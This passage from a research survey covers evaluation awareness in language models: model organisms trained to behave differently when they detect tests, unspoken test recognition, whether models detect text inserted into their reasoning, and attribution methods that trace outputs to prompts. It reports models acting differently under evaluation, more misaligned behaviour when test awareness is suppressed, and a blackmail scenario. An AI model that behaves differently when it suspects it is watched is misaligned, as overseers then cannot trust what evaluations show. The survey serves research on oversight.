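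When instructed to answer without reasoning, the model used type hints about 25% of the time in the evaluation setting and made almost no remarks about being tested. This rate is above the 11% for ordinary use but well below the rate after resampling, so reasoning that never mentions a test seems to carry part of the influence, perhaps through phrases about "professional coding standards". The project distinguishes three routes by which the prompt can affect the behaviour: an explicit remark, other reasoning shaped by the test setting, and a direct route that bypasses the written reasoning. It estimates that, with the remarks resampled away, the second and third routes each add about 15 percentage points to a base rate of about 10%. This assumes that the direct route is equally strong whether or not the model reasons. The estimates are also fragile, because most other wordings of the evaluation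 and deployment prompts produced a much smaller difference between the two settings.

Other experiments with organisms also suggest that the behaviour can persist without the remark. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams resampled a Nemotron organism's reasoning until they detected no remarks. It still used type hints 7.0 points more often in test-like settings than in deployment-like ones. In a smaller organism based on Qwen3.5, the remaining gap was 65.3 points. In *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalisation?*, Kroiz, Kocher and Hua also found evidence of test awareness without a written remark.

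The remark may still affect the model's behaviour. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* used steering, which adds a chosen pattern of numbers to a model's internal state while it writes. Steering a model organism towards a sense of being tested increased the trained behaviour without a proportional increase in remarks, but further steering experiments indicated that writing the remark reinforced the change. The prompt may start the behaviour and the remark may then strengthen it, much as a hint can work both directly and through the reasoning.

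These organisms show what is possible but not how common it is, because researchers trained them to behave differently in tests. In ordinary models, internal signs of a test are only weakly linked to written remarks about one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal signal that separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six open-weight models they studied. The signal's rank correlation with how clearly the model wrote about a test stayed below 0.19, and in most models it was no better than a random signal's. The correlation may be weak partly because at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no such remark, which leaves little to correlate. Steering along the signal led several of the models to write about tests more often.

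In an experiment that Hobbhahn also discusses, Anthropic used steering to suppress some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then remarked less often that it was being tested, and its behaviour was misaligned more often. But the steering changed the model's internal state, which could have affected both, so the experiment doesn't show that the model misbehaved because it made fewer of these remarks.

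A model that stops writing that it is being tested may still recognise tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two Claude models. When asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Opus 4.5 mentioned a test unprompted in 11.0% of evaluations, and Opus 4.6 did so in 2.3%. Asking could make a model notice the test, so the figures obtained by asking may overstate what the models recognised during the interaction.

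To avoid this problem, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognises a test, and not to mention the test in its reasoning. On the exam-like questions of MMLU, the sign appeared in 90.8% of answers, while the reasoning mentioned a test question in 17% of the runs they checked. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the sign never appeared unless the system prompt gave the model the name it had learned to associate with the sign. With the name alone, the sign appeared in 5.0% of answers. When the prompt also described the session as an evaluation, it appeared in 94.3%. The organism therefore seems to rely on obvious cues, but none of the methods they tried for reading its internal state reliably predicted the sign. Montoya and colleagues had more success with the type-hint organisms, where the internal signal still separated test-like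 from deployment-like tasks after the remarks were gone.

### What could explain the conflicting results

The choice of benchmark probably explains much of the difference in results. Kimi K2.5, one of the eight models Knecht and colleagues tested, showed almost no effect on their safety benchmark, but a remark about being tested made it refuse more often on FORTRESS. The eight models rarely gave harmful answers on the safety benchmark even without such a remark, so the remark couldn't make them much safer. FORTRESS leaves more room for change because its harmful requests are written to get past safeguards. Qwen3-32B refused 44.7% of the time on the FORTRESS requests that Zhuang and Aranguri used, so its refusal rate could easily rise or fall.

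Benchmarks also differ in how clearly a remark about being tested points to a right answer. Suspecting a safety test is an obvious reason to refuse a request for explosives, but it gives little guidance in a moral dilemma. In the blackmail scenario, where the safe choice does seem clear, the UK AI Security Institute observed that Kimi K2.5 was about as likely to blackmail whether or not it wrote that it was being tested. The institute didn't edit the reasoning for this comparison, so something else could have masked an effect. The comparison still suggests that the FORTRESS result doesn't hold for everything Kimi K2.5 does.

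Models also differ in how they respond. Qwen3-32B was the most responsive of the eight models on safety, and the study of ability and safety remarks relied mainly on it. The results from Schoen and colleagues are for o3, a closed model whose training had made remarks about tests much more common. Averaging across models, or across remarks that name different kinds of test, can hide shifts that partly cancel out.

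Position explains less than it first appears to. Zhuang and Aranguri inserted their remarks at random points in the reasoning, often more than a third of the way in, and the wording still changed the refusal rate. So Qwen3-32B's decision can't be fully settled early in its reasoning, at least on these requests. Refusals may be settled later than opinions on political statements. Comparing positions on a single benchmark, with the same remarks and controls, would help separate the effect of position from that of the task.

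The studies may be counting different remarks. When Heidari and colleagues had a judge model rate the responses of the trained OLMo 3 models from 0 to 3, about 3–6% scored above zero. With a scale from 0 to 100 and different instructions, the share rose to 57–67%. A study that counts vague hints as test remarks would put many more runs in the group with remarks, and averaging could then hide a real effect of explicit remarks.

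## Whether a model can tell its own words from inserted ones

Researchers who insert an error or a remark about being tested into a model's chain of thought want to know how the model would respond if it had written those words itself. If the model treats inserted words differently from its own, the experiment measures something else.

A transformer keeps no record of who chose a token. The keys and values at the position of "1964" in the invented biography are the same whether the decoding rule draws it or an experimenter types it. A model can therefore detect an insertion only indirectly. The inserted words may be unlikely given the earlier text or clash with the model's usual style or views, or the software that inserted them may have left a trace. An unlikely word that the model sampled itself should also look inserted.

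### A word the model did not choose

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested how Anthropic's Claude models judge whether they meant to write a word. The model read a short sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and had to name the word that the sentence brought to mind. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically answered that it was an accident.

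A model could reach this answer by working out afterwards that "bread" is an unlikely reply, or by using what it had computed before the word appeared. To find out which, Lindsey added a pattern representing bread to the model's internal state while it processed the text before the inserted reply. The pattern was the model's state just before answering "Tell me about bread", minus its average state for 100 other words. The visible text stayed the same, but the model more often accepted the word as intended, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

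Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the model disowned the word in each answer. In one control, Lindsey planted an unrelated concept. In another, Lindsey planted the matching concept only after the inserted word, during the question about it, which had no similar effect. Lindsey also measured how well the model could repeat the sentence, to check that the planted concept had not overwritten it.

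Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4 showed the largest drop in disowned words among the nine released models tested, which went back to Claude 3 Haiku. Many of the others showed a smaller drop. The comparison used each model's best combination of layer and strength. With only 50 pairs, choosing the best combination could produce a small drop by chance, so the evidence for the models with smaller drops is limited.

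Lindsey also cautions that the study used very few wordings of the question, that the planted states never occur in training, and that the patterns may carry unintended meanings as well. The planted concept could also have changed what the sentence seemed to be about, which would make "bread" a reasonable reply without any stored intention to say it. Lindsey accepts that the model may draw on anything between the raw text and a finished prediction. Still, the experiment shows that the answer depends on internal states from before the inserted word.

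This may help explain why Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences had less effect than sentences the model had sampled. An inserted sentence that the model was likely to write anyway matches its earlier predictions, while a handwritten one often doesn't.

### Recognising a style

The style of longer passages also offers clues to who wrote them. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, showed the model one text at a time and asked whether it had written the text. They counted how often the model gave "Yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a human's, so guessing would score 50%. The model scored 57–66% on three of the four sets of texts and 52% on the fourth, which could easily be chance. The version without instruction tuning scored 48–50%, so the ability probably comes from that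 tuning.

The model seems to recognise the style of AI assistants more than its own writing. When the two texts in a pair were similar in length, it could still tell its own from a human's, but it largely lost the ability to tell its own from another AI model's. The model usually assigned higher probability to its own texts than to human ones, which would have been a good clue, but its answers barely correlated with this difference.

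Ackerman and Panickssery then compared the model's internal states for texts that it had correctly identified as its own or as human. The average difference gave them a direction, a pattern they could strengthen or weaken. Adding it at layer 16 of 32, at the point where the model answers, made the model claim to have written nearly every text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing nearly all of them. When they strengthened the direction, the model claimed a news report about election lawsuits that it otherwise attributed to a journalist. Removing the direction cut the share of texts it claimed from about 50% to under 30%, regardless of who had written them.

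They also added the direction only to the text being judged, not to the position where the model answers. This changed the model's judgment too, so the direction affects how the model reads a text as well as which answer it gives. The passages that activated the direction most were cheerful and conversational, and those at the other extreme were unpleasant or technical. The model might therefore mistake an experimenter's polite, helpful sentence for its own more easily than a blunt one.

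### Detecting an insertion and resisting it

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) test this problem for insertion studies most directly in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They used harmless choices, such as indie or blockbuster games, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its reply, or a complete earlier reply. After the model continued, they asked it whether any of its previous words had been inserted.

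Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9–35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged unaltered text. Only four of the eight models did better than chance. When Wang and colleagues tried other ways of asking, such as letting the model reason or describing the method in more detail, Opus 4.5 flagged up to 95% of insertions into its reasoning. That figure may not apply to real reasoning, because for closed models the researchers had to imitate a reasoning section inside the visible reply.

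Flagging an insertion and resisting it turned out to be largely separate. Opus 4.5 often did one without the other:

| Place of the inserted text | Flagged it but followed it | Rejected it without flagging it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of the reply | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier reply | 4% | 28% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |

An unfamiliar style mainly made models more likely to flag inserted text, while a preference they didn't share mainly made them return to their original answer. So a model may drop an inserted claim just because it disagrees with it, or follow the claim yet identify it as inserted when asked.

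The results were less consistent in longer tasks. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of inserted histories in which an assistant had behaved badly, but the researchers had no comparable histories of its own, so how often it would wrongly disown those is unknown. It distinguished its own work from other models' well on software tasks but was close to chance on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim successful work than failures. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything in the software tasks, including most of its own successful work.

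Some apparent recognition came from hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a clue, and removing them changed the results substantially. An earlier post by some of the same researchers, *Prefill awareness* (Africa, Souly and colleagues), found that the ability was inconsistent and shallow, and that models rarely mentioned tampering unless asked. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), none of ten open-weight models reliably recognised harmful replies that someone else had started for them, and on average they said they had intended 25.3% of those replies.

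### Concepts that are active but unwritten

A model can also continue from an inserted statement as if the model had written it, even while its internal state shows a conflict. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) examined this with the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens finds the internal pattern that makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to write that token now or later. Applied to an internal state, the lens gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to write, including words that never appear in its reply.

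The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, where neither choice was obviously right. They then started its reply with the option it had not preferred. Right after the inserted choice, the lens showed a strong signal for "BUT". This signal was much weaker when they inserted the preferred option, a factual error, or a choice that contradicted someone else's stated views. It was also much weaker in the version of the model not yet trained as an assistant.

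The written replies showed almost no sign of this conflict. The model argued for the inserted option in 88% of cases and stopped in 11%. Someone reading only the text would conclude that the model had accepted the inserted preference. When the insertion was instead a factual error or misstated someone else's views, the model argued for it only 3% of the time. The researchers did not remove the internal "BUT", so the experiment doesn't show whether it affected the argument that followed.

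A concept that is never written down can determine an answer, though. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the same research, gives the example of the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers "8", and "spider" is active internally although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered "6".

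An unwritten concept is harder to remove than a self-mention, because deleting text doesn't stop the network from computing the concept again from the prompt. Much of the network's internal activity is also unavailable for the model to report. When the researchers split the internal patterns for individual concepts into a part that the lens captures and a remainder, the captured part made up only 6–7% of the variation. But swapping the captured part for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

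### How far to trust a model's account

A model that correctly reports that something unusual happened inside it may still invent the details. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, planted 821 concepts in two large open-weight models, told them this might happen, and asked what they detected. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported a planted concept in 4–54% of its coherent answers but named the right one in only 1–14%. It never reported one when nothing had been planted. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple".

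In one version of the experiment, researchers replaced the model's "Ok." earlier in the conversation with an odd word, such as "Bread." When no concept was planted, neither model reported a planted thought, despite the strange reply. When the matching concept was planted, the visible word helped the models name it much more than it helped them notice it. At one layer, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8%. The models therefore seem to notice the disturbance internally but rely partly on the text when explaining it.

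A model's denial can also be misleading. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), planting a concept in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B raised the probability that it would report one only from 0.2% to 0.3%, although its later layers contained a clear signal that faded just before the output. After the model read a document explaining how it might access its earlier states, the probability was 39.9% with a planted concept and 0.8% without one. Some of this increase may reflect general uncertainty, because planting also shifted answers to confusing factual questions by up to 25.8 points. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, so no single wording reliably brings out what a model can detect.

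Having written an answer doesn't seem to help a model judge whether it is right, either. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had three Qwen3 models answer factual questions and immediately judge their own answers. They also gave the same answers to a separate copy of each model, with and without the reasoning:

| | Answers that were right | Accepted by the model itself | Accepted by a copy that saw the reasoning | Accepted by a copy that saw only the answer |
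|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36.6% | 61.4% | 61.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.4% | 71.5% | 70.9% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.9% | 79.5% | 83.9% | 85.1% |

The models accepted far too many of their own answers, at nearly the same rate as copies that read the reasoning as outsiders. Reading the reasoning made the copies of the two smaller models more lenient. The largest model was already so lenient without the reasoning that adding it made little difference. Stronger judges, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, were often more sceptical of the Qwen models' reasoning, but Tu and colleagues did not test how those judges assess their own reasoning.

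A model's account of where its words came from is therefore weak evidence, especially when it claims authorship. Suppose half the passages in a set are insertions like those in Wang and colleagues' preference test. If Opus 4.5 flags 35% of the insertions and none of its own passages, it will be right about 61% of the time when it says a passage is its own. If it flags only 9%, it will be right about 52% of the time. Opus 4.5 was reliable in that test when it denied writing a passage, but Opus 4.6's denials on software tasks were not reliable. The software that runs the model can settle the question by recording which tokens the model sampled and which someone inserted.

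## Attributing one response to the prompt or to the model's own words

If a model's summary of a contract gives the wrong date, a lawyer may want to know which clause the date came from. A record of the tokens the model sampled doesn't explain why it sampled them. Attribution methods try to answer such questions by scoring how much each possible source contributed to the output. After the first token of a reply, the possible sources include the model's own words.

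### What caused "noir"?

Nguyen uses a short translation to show that a question like this can mean several things, even when the model, the reply and the scoring method stay the same. A model told to translate "The dog is black" into French writes "Le chien est noir." If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict what comes next. If only the prompt can receive credit, most goes to "black", which accounts for the meaning. If the question is instead which parts of the prompt explain the whole French sentence, the scores depend on the probabilities of all its tokens.

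Nguyen therefore proposes that attribution scores come with an "attribution contract" that specifies the quantity to explain (such as a token's probability), what stays fixed, which output is in question, how the model generates text, and which tokens can receive credit. A fixed token remains in the input but receives no credit.

Without these details, it is easy to treat credit for the model's own tokens as an answer to a question about the prompt, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. Suppose a summary contains a false claim that isn't in the source document. Someone scores all the earlier tokens and finds that most of the credit falls on the words just before the claim, and little on the document. These scores only measure what helped the model predict the claim once the preceding words were there, so they don't rule out that the document contributed to the error. To find out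 which passage contributed, Nguyen would keep the earlier part of the summary fixed and give credit only to the document. The choice matters in practice because the first set of scores would lead someone to examine how the model generates text, while the second would lead them to a passage in the document.

Scores that keep the earlier text fixed miss a passage's indirect influence, which occurs when the passage leads the model to write a sentence that later leads to the false fact. In the invented example of the professor's hint, most of the influence was indirect.

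### How much credit the model's own words receive

Nguyen measured the shares on 120 questions from Natural Questions, a public question-answering dataset. The model, OLMoE-1B-7B, gave greedy answers of up to 16 tokens. The scores came from Integrated Gradients, a method that starts from a neutral input in which every token's vector is zero and moves in small steps to the real input. Along the way, it adds up how strongly the output responds to each token:

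A_i = (x_i − b_i) ∫ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

Here x is the real input, b is the neutral one, f is the raw score of the token that the model chose, and A_i is the credit for component i of the input. On average, the credit (ignoring plus and minus signs) divided as follows:

| Source | Share of credit |
|---|---|
| The model's own earlier tokens | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
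| The system prompt | 10% |
| Formatting tokens of the chat template | 36% |

Much of the last share went to the token that marks the beginning of the text, which attracts attention without carrying content. The 29% is large for such short answers, since even in an answer of 16 tokens, the average token has only 7.5 generated tokens before it.

When Nguyen excluded the model's own tokens from receiving credit, about half of the top five prompt tokens changed (an overlap of 0.56). This reordering isn't specific to excluding the model's own tokens, because more technical choices had a similar effect. Explaining the output token's probability instead of its raw score gave an overlap of 0.54, and explaining its log-probability gave 0.60.

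These figures come from a single method applied to short answers, and the method did not work well on this model. Integrated Gradients scores should add up to the difference in f between the real and the neutral input. In a test on 60 of the questions, the sum missed that difference by a median of 47% with 200 steps and 121% with 50. This happened mainly because OLMoE sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and which ones it uses changes abruptly between the neutral and the real input. The rankings were still informative, since for 91% of the target tokens, removing the highest-ranked tokens first did more damage than removing tokens in random order.

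The share of credit also depends on how far the reply has progressed. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, measured this in Qwen3-4B with five sampled answers to each of 40 questions. They used a different method, which breaks part of the network's activity into simpler features and estimates each feature's direct effect on the next token. The question received most of the credit early in the answer. The model's own words received an equal share around the 25th token and about 55% by the 30th.

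The questions were short and came without further instructions, so by the 25th token the model had probably written more words than the question contained. The crossover would presumably come later with a long document in the prompt. Cho and colleagues looked at no more than 32 positions, so they did not test what happens in a reply of several hundred tokens.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, tracked a prompt's influence over longer distances, up to about 2,000 tokens. Xiang placed the same human-written passage after two different prompts and measured how much the model's internal states still differed. The difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the distance from the prompt in tokens. In trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers. With α = 0.6, the difference falls to about a quarter of its size each time the distance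 grows tenfold.

A likely cause is dilution, since a prompt of fixed length makes up a shrinking share of the text that attention covers as the response grows. Early in training, boosting attention to the prompt to cancel this dilution stopped the decay.

The same passage followed both prompts, so this experiment measures only the prompt's direct influence. In ordinary use, different prompts lead to different replies, and Xiang suggests that the generated text itself carries lasting traces of the prompt, such as the language of the conversation. The passages were also Wikipedia text unrelated to the prompts, so the model had little need to draw on the prompts. A model answering questions about a document in its prompt may draw on it in every sentence, and its dependence on the prompt would then fade more slowly.

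A model's own words can also have lasting effects. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that the first word of a chain of thought, such as "First" or "Okay", influenced how long the reasoning became, so its effect extended beyond the text immediately after it.

### Removing sources at random

Another way to assign credit is to remove a source and see whether the reply becomes less likely. ContextCite, which Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this with many random combinations of sources. It divides the context into parts such as sentences, leaves out a random selection, and computes how likely the model would be to produce the original reply. After repeating this dozens of times, it fits a linear formula:

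predicted score = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + … + w_n v_n

Here v_i is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is absent, and the fitted weight w_i is the sentence's attribution score.

Removing random combinations of sources helps when two sources contain the same information. Suppose either of two sentences is enough for the model to give the right answer. Removing one at a time changes nothing, so both appear useless. If each is removed at random half the time, both are missing in a quarter of the trials, and the fit assigns each half the credit.

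If the target is one statement in the middle of a reply, the input includes the model's earlier statements as well as the prompt. Removing a sentence from the prompt leaves those statements in place, so the method again misses any influence the sentence had through them. One remedy is to treat the most important earlier text as a new target and repeat the process, as *Tokengeist* (2026) does across the turns of a conversation.

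ContextCite is also expensive, because each new reply needs dozens of runs of the model. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, replaced most of these runs with a method called AT2, which predicts the effect of removing a source from the attention it receives. Averaging over all attention heads is unreliable, since many heads attend to text that has little to do with the answer. AT2 therefore learns a weight for each head:

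score of source s = Σ θ_h × (attention from the reply to s in head h)

To learn the weights θ_h, the researchers removed random sets of tokens from 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, and adjusted the weights until the scores predicted the changes in the reply's probability. This one-time training takes about as much computation as 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new reply then takes less than half the time of a single run.

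They also used AT2 to trace a model's answers to its written reasoning, a task they call thought attribution. The model was DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, and the questions tested reading comprehension and opinions on global issues. AT2 predicted the effects of removing parts of the reasoning or the accompanying text about as well as a formula fitted to each reply separately, using many removals. It consistently outperformed average attention and a simple gradient method. Weights learned on exam-style problems in law, logic and maths worked nearly as well as weights learned on the kinds of question used in the test.

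AT2 is a form of flat attribution because it treats the reasoning and the prompt as parallel sources and doesn't trace one back to the other. If the model copied a number from a newspaper article into its reasoning and then used the copy in its answer, AT2 can identify the copy as important, but the article may receive little credit. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues instead build a causal model of how the parts of a written chain affect later parts, which at least represents links within the reasoning.

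### Adding up the paths

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace the prompt's influence through the model's own words. Their method, CAGE, can build on any existing way of scoring a token's direct sources, and usually treats whole sentences as units.

CAGE first scores every earlier unit, from the prompt and the reply alike, for its direct influence on each unit of the reply. The scores form a table with one row for each unit of the reply. It then sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its sum, so that the direct sources of each unit have shares that add up to 1. Call the resulting table A, with empty rows added for the prompt. Multiplying A by itself gives the influence that passes through exactly one intermediate unit, A³ gives the influence that passes through two, and so on. The total is

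Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)^(−1),

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The series ends after finitely many terms because each unit can draw only on earlier ones. To explain several units at once, CAGE adds up their rows in Y.

An invented example shows how this can change the ranking. The prompt for the scientist's biography contains two sentences. Sentence p1 says that she was born in 1964, and p2 says that she became director of her institute in 1994. The model writes the birth year (g1) and later her age on becoming director, 30 (g2). The year draws 0.9 of its direct influence from p1 and 0.1 from p2. The age draws 0.1 from p1, 0.3 from p2 and 0.6 from the year that the model has already written. The credit for the age is then:

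| | p1 (birth) | p2 (appointment) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Through the written year | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| Total | 0.64 | 0.36 |

Direct scores rank the appointment first, but the birth sentence contributes more once you include its influence on the year the model wrote. You can also read the totals as probabilities. If you start at the age and keep stepping back to a source, choosing each with a probability equal to its share, until you reach the prompt, the chance of ending at p1 is 0.64.

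If a later word draws only on the age, its totals are also 0.64 and 0.36, but 0.60 of the credit passes through both the age and the year. The matrix formula includes all such paths. The paper also gives a sum for a single token, which misses paths with more than one intermediate token unless one updates the rows in turn.

### Where path sums helped

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They compared it with the usual practice of adding up the prompt's direct scores, using the same five scoring methods for both.

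One test used arithmetic word problems with the filler "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. A real sentence counted as covered if it received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. These are the average shares of real sentences covered in the two larger models:

| Scoring method | Llama 3 8B, direct | Llama 3 8B, CAGE | Qwen 3 8B, direct | Qwen 3 8B, CAGE |
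|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank out a sentence | 26% | 44% | 23% | 43% |
| Replace it with another model's text | 31% | 47% | 25% | 44% |
| Blank it out, compare all token probabilities | 44% | 50% | 42% | 45% |
| Integrated Gradients | 16.0% | 15.1% | 58.2% | 58.0% |
| Integrated Gradients × attention | 14.8% | 15.3% | 40.6% | 39.9% |

Across all four models, CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average relative improvement of 40%. The three losses were small, and all are in the bottom two rows of the table. CAGE helped most with methods that blank out or replace sentences, and the direct scores from those methods covered few of the real sentences. The best result for any model was only 64%. The measure also assumes that a good explanation gives each real sentence roughly equal credit, which may not suit every problem.

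The other test removed sentences from the prompt in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original output became less likely. A faster fall suggests the scores identified the right sentences. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, by an average of 11% to 16% depending on the data and models. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185 on a scale where lower is better. The test only recalculates the probability of the original output, so it doesn't show what the model would have written without the removed sentences.

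When a reply is only one unit long, CAGE gives the same result as direct scoring because there are no intermediate steps.

In one of the datasets, the task was to list facts from the prompt. One reply contained facts 2, 3 and 5, and the researchers used CAGE to explain the last two. CAGE also credited fact 2. Walker and Ewetz take this to mean that the model was keeping track of facts it had already listed. This fits Yan and Jia's finding that earlier answers affect later ones in lists of cities. However, the researchers had chosen the facts in these replies themselves, so the result may not describe how the model makes its own lists.

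### What path sums leave out

Dropping negative scores removes evidence that a source made a statement less likely, and it can also hide support for the final answer. Suppose an instruction in the prompt makes the model less likely to raise an objection, and the objection would have made the answer less likely. The instruction then supports the answer through two negative links, but CAGE drops both scores and so leaves out this indirect support.

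Walker and Ewetz respond that negative scores make the totals unstable, because signs flip and contributions cancel as the scores pass through the graph. They tested this with 100 inputs from MorehopQA, a dataset of questions that need several reasoning steps. The figures for Qwen 3 8B come from the sentence-removal test, where lower is better:

| | Direct scores | Full CAGE | Rows not adjusted to sum to 1 | Negative scores also kept |
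|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank out a sentence | 0.241 | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.214 |
| Integrated Gradients × attention | 0.364 | 0.351 | 0.346 | 0.354 |

Adjusting the rows helped considerably when the scores came from blanking out sentences, but barely mattered for the other method. When the rows were left unadjusted, keeping negative scores made little further difference. No version both kept negative scores and adjusted the rows, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of dropping negative scores.

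Making each row sum to 1 also means that the prompt always ends up with all the credit, even if the model took a fact mainly from its weights. If the biography's prompt had not mentioned the birth year, CAGE would still have divided the credit for "1964" among the prompt's other sentences. We can therefore use the totals to rank the parts of a prompt, but not to establish that the prompt was responsible at all.

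Path sums are also linear. They multiply the influences along each path and add the results. In the original example of the professor's hint, the path through statement S contributes 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the direct path contributes 0.10, which gives the right total effect on answer A, 0.46.

The calculation fails in the version where the hint helps only if S is present. In a finished reply that contains S, removing the hint lowers the probability of A by 0.10, while removing S lowers it by 0.70. The path sum is then 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.52, but the true total effect is 0.44. The sum is too high because it counts some of the joint effect of the hint and S on both routes.

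Walker and Ewetz accept that CAGE simplifies what happens inside the network, and point out that many other attribution methods are linear too. Pramanik, Bastian and Maliha (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that linear approximations miss too much of how a model generates text. Their method also measures second-order effects, which are how a change in one token alters the influence of another. This addresses interactions like the one between the hint and S, but doesn't by itself trace influence back through the model's earlier words.

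### Images, and whether to add up every path

The same approach can trace a reply back to parts of an image. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, developed VTRACE for models that process both images and text. These models receive an image as a grid of patches, each of which acts like a token. In one example, an officer's cap was important evidence for the answer, but it influenced the answer through words in the model's reasoning, such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct scoring ranked the cap 164th of 176 patches. Following only the strongest path moved it up to 51st, and adding up all the paths moved it to 2nd.

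By default, VTRACE uses the same sum over paths as CAGE, but it takes the direct scores from the network's attention layers and doesn't make each row sum to 1. Image patches tend to score too low compared with words, so VTRACE rescales the two groups. It masks the image, the text and then both, measures how much less likely the reply becomes each time, and uses the results to set each group's share of the total credit.

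Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six visual reasoning benchmarks, mainly using Qwen3-VL-8B. In one test, they began with a blurred image and masked text, restored the highest-ranked parts first, and measured how quickly the original reply became likely again. VTRACE's average score was 7.1% better than the best competing method's. When they instead removed the highest-ranked parts first, its average score was 18.0% better. VTRACE outperformed HETA, among other methods, on every benchmark.

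Much of the improvement came from the indirect paths. Removing them lowered VTRACE's score on the restoration test from 0.610 to 0.470, while removing the rescaling lowered it only to 0.602. The tests mostly used single images, so it is unclear how well the method would work with many images or in long tasks.

*RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about adding up every path. Inside the network, information can move from one token to another at each layer, so distant tokens have far more routes to the answer. In a 28-layer network, the token just before the answer position has 28 routes to it, while a token 100 places back has about 3 × 10^27. Adding up all the routes therefore favours early tokens, regardless of their content. One established method that does this ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts given to Qwen3 models.

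Jin and colleagues instead score each token by its single best route. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.68 with the effect of replacing the token, well above the correlations for the methods that add up all the routes.

The conflict with VTRACE may be smaller than it looks. Jin and colleagues asked models to find an answer in the prompt and give it immediately, so the prompt could not influence the answer through written reasoning. In Yuan and colleagues' tasks, one piece of evidence could affect many words of the reasoning, so the strongest path would capture only a small part of its influence.

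The bias towards early tokens also shouldn't affect how CAGE ranks the parts of a prompt, at least not in the same way. CAGE has no links between prompt sentences, so an early sentence can't gain extra paths through later ones. If every link into a given unit of the reply had the same weight, all the prompt sentences would receive the same total. VTRACE includes links between parts of the input and doesn't make the rows sum to 1, so it may be more exposed to this bias.

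## Following a claim back through a conversation

In a long conversation, a model's claim can rest on a restatement of a restatement, and someone who wants to check it may have to go back many turns. (A turn is one message from the user or the model, or one result from a tool such as a booking database.)

*Tokengeist* gives the example of an AI agent that handles cancellations for an airline. These are the turns that matter:

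| Turn | What it contains |
|---|---|
| 3 | The customer gives a user ID |
| 9 | A database lookup returns a record with an insurance field |
| 23 | The customer gives a health reason for cancelling |
| 24 | The agent concludes that the insurance applies |
| 27 | A message confirms the cancellation |
| 28 | The agent promises that "your travel insurance will provide a full refund" |

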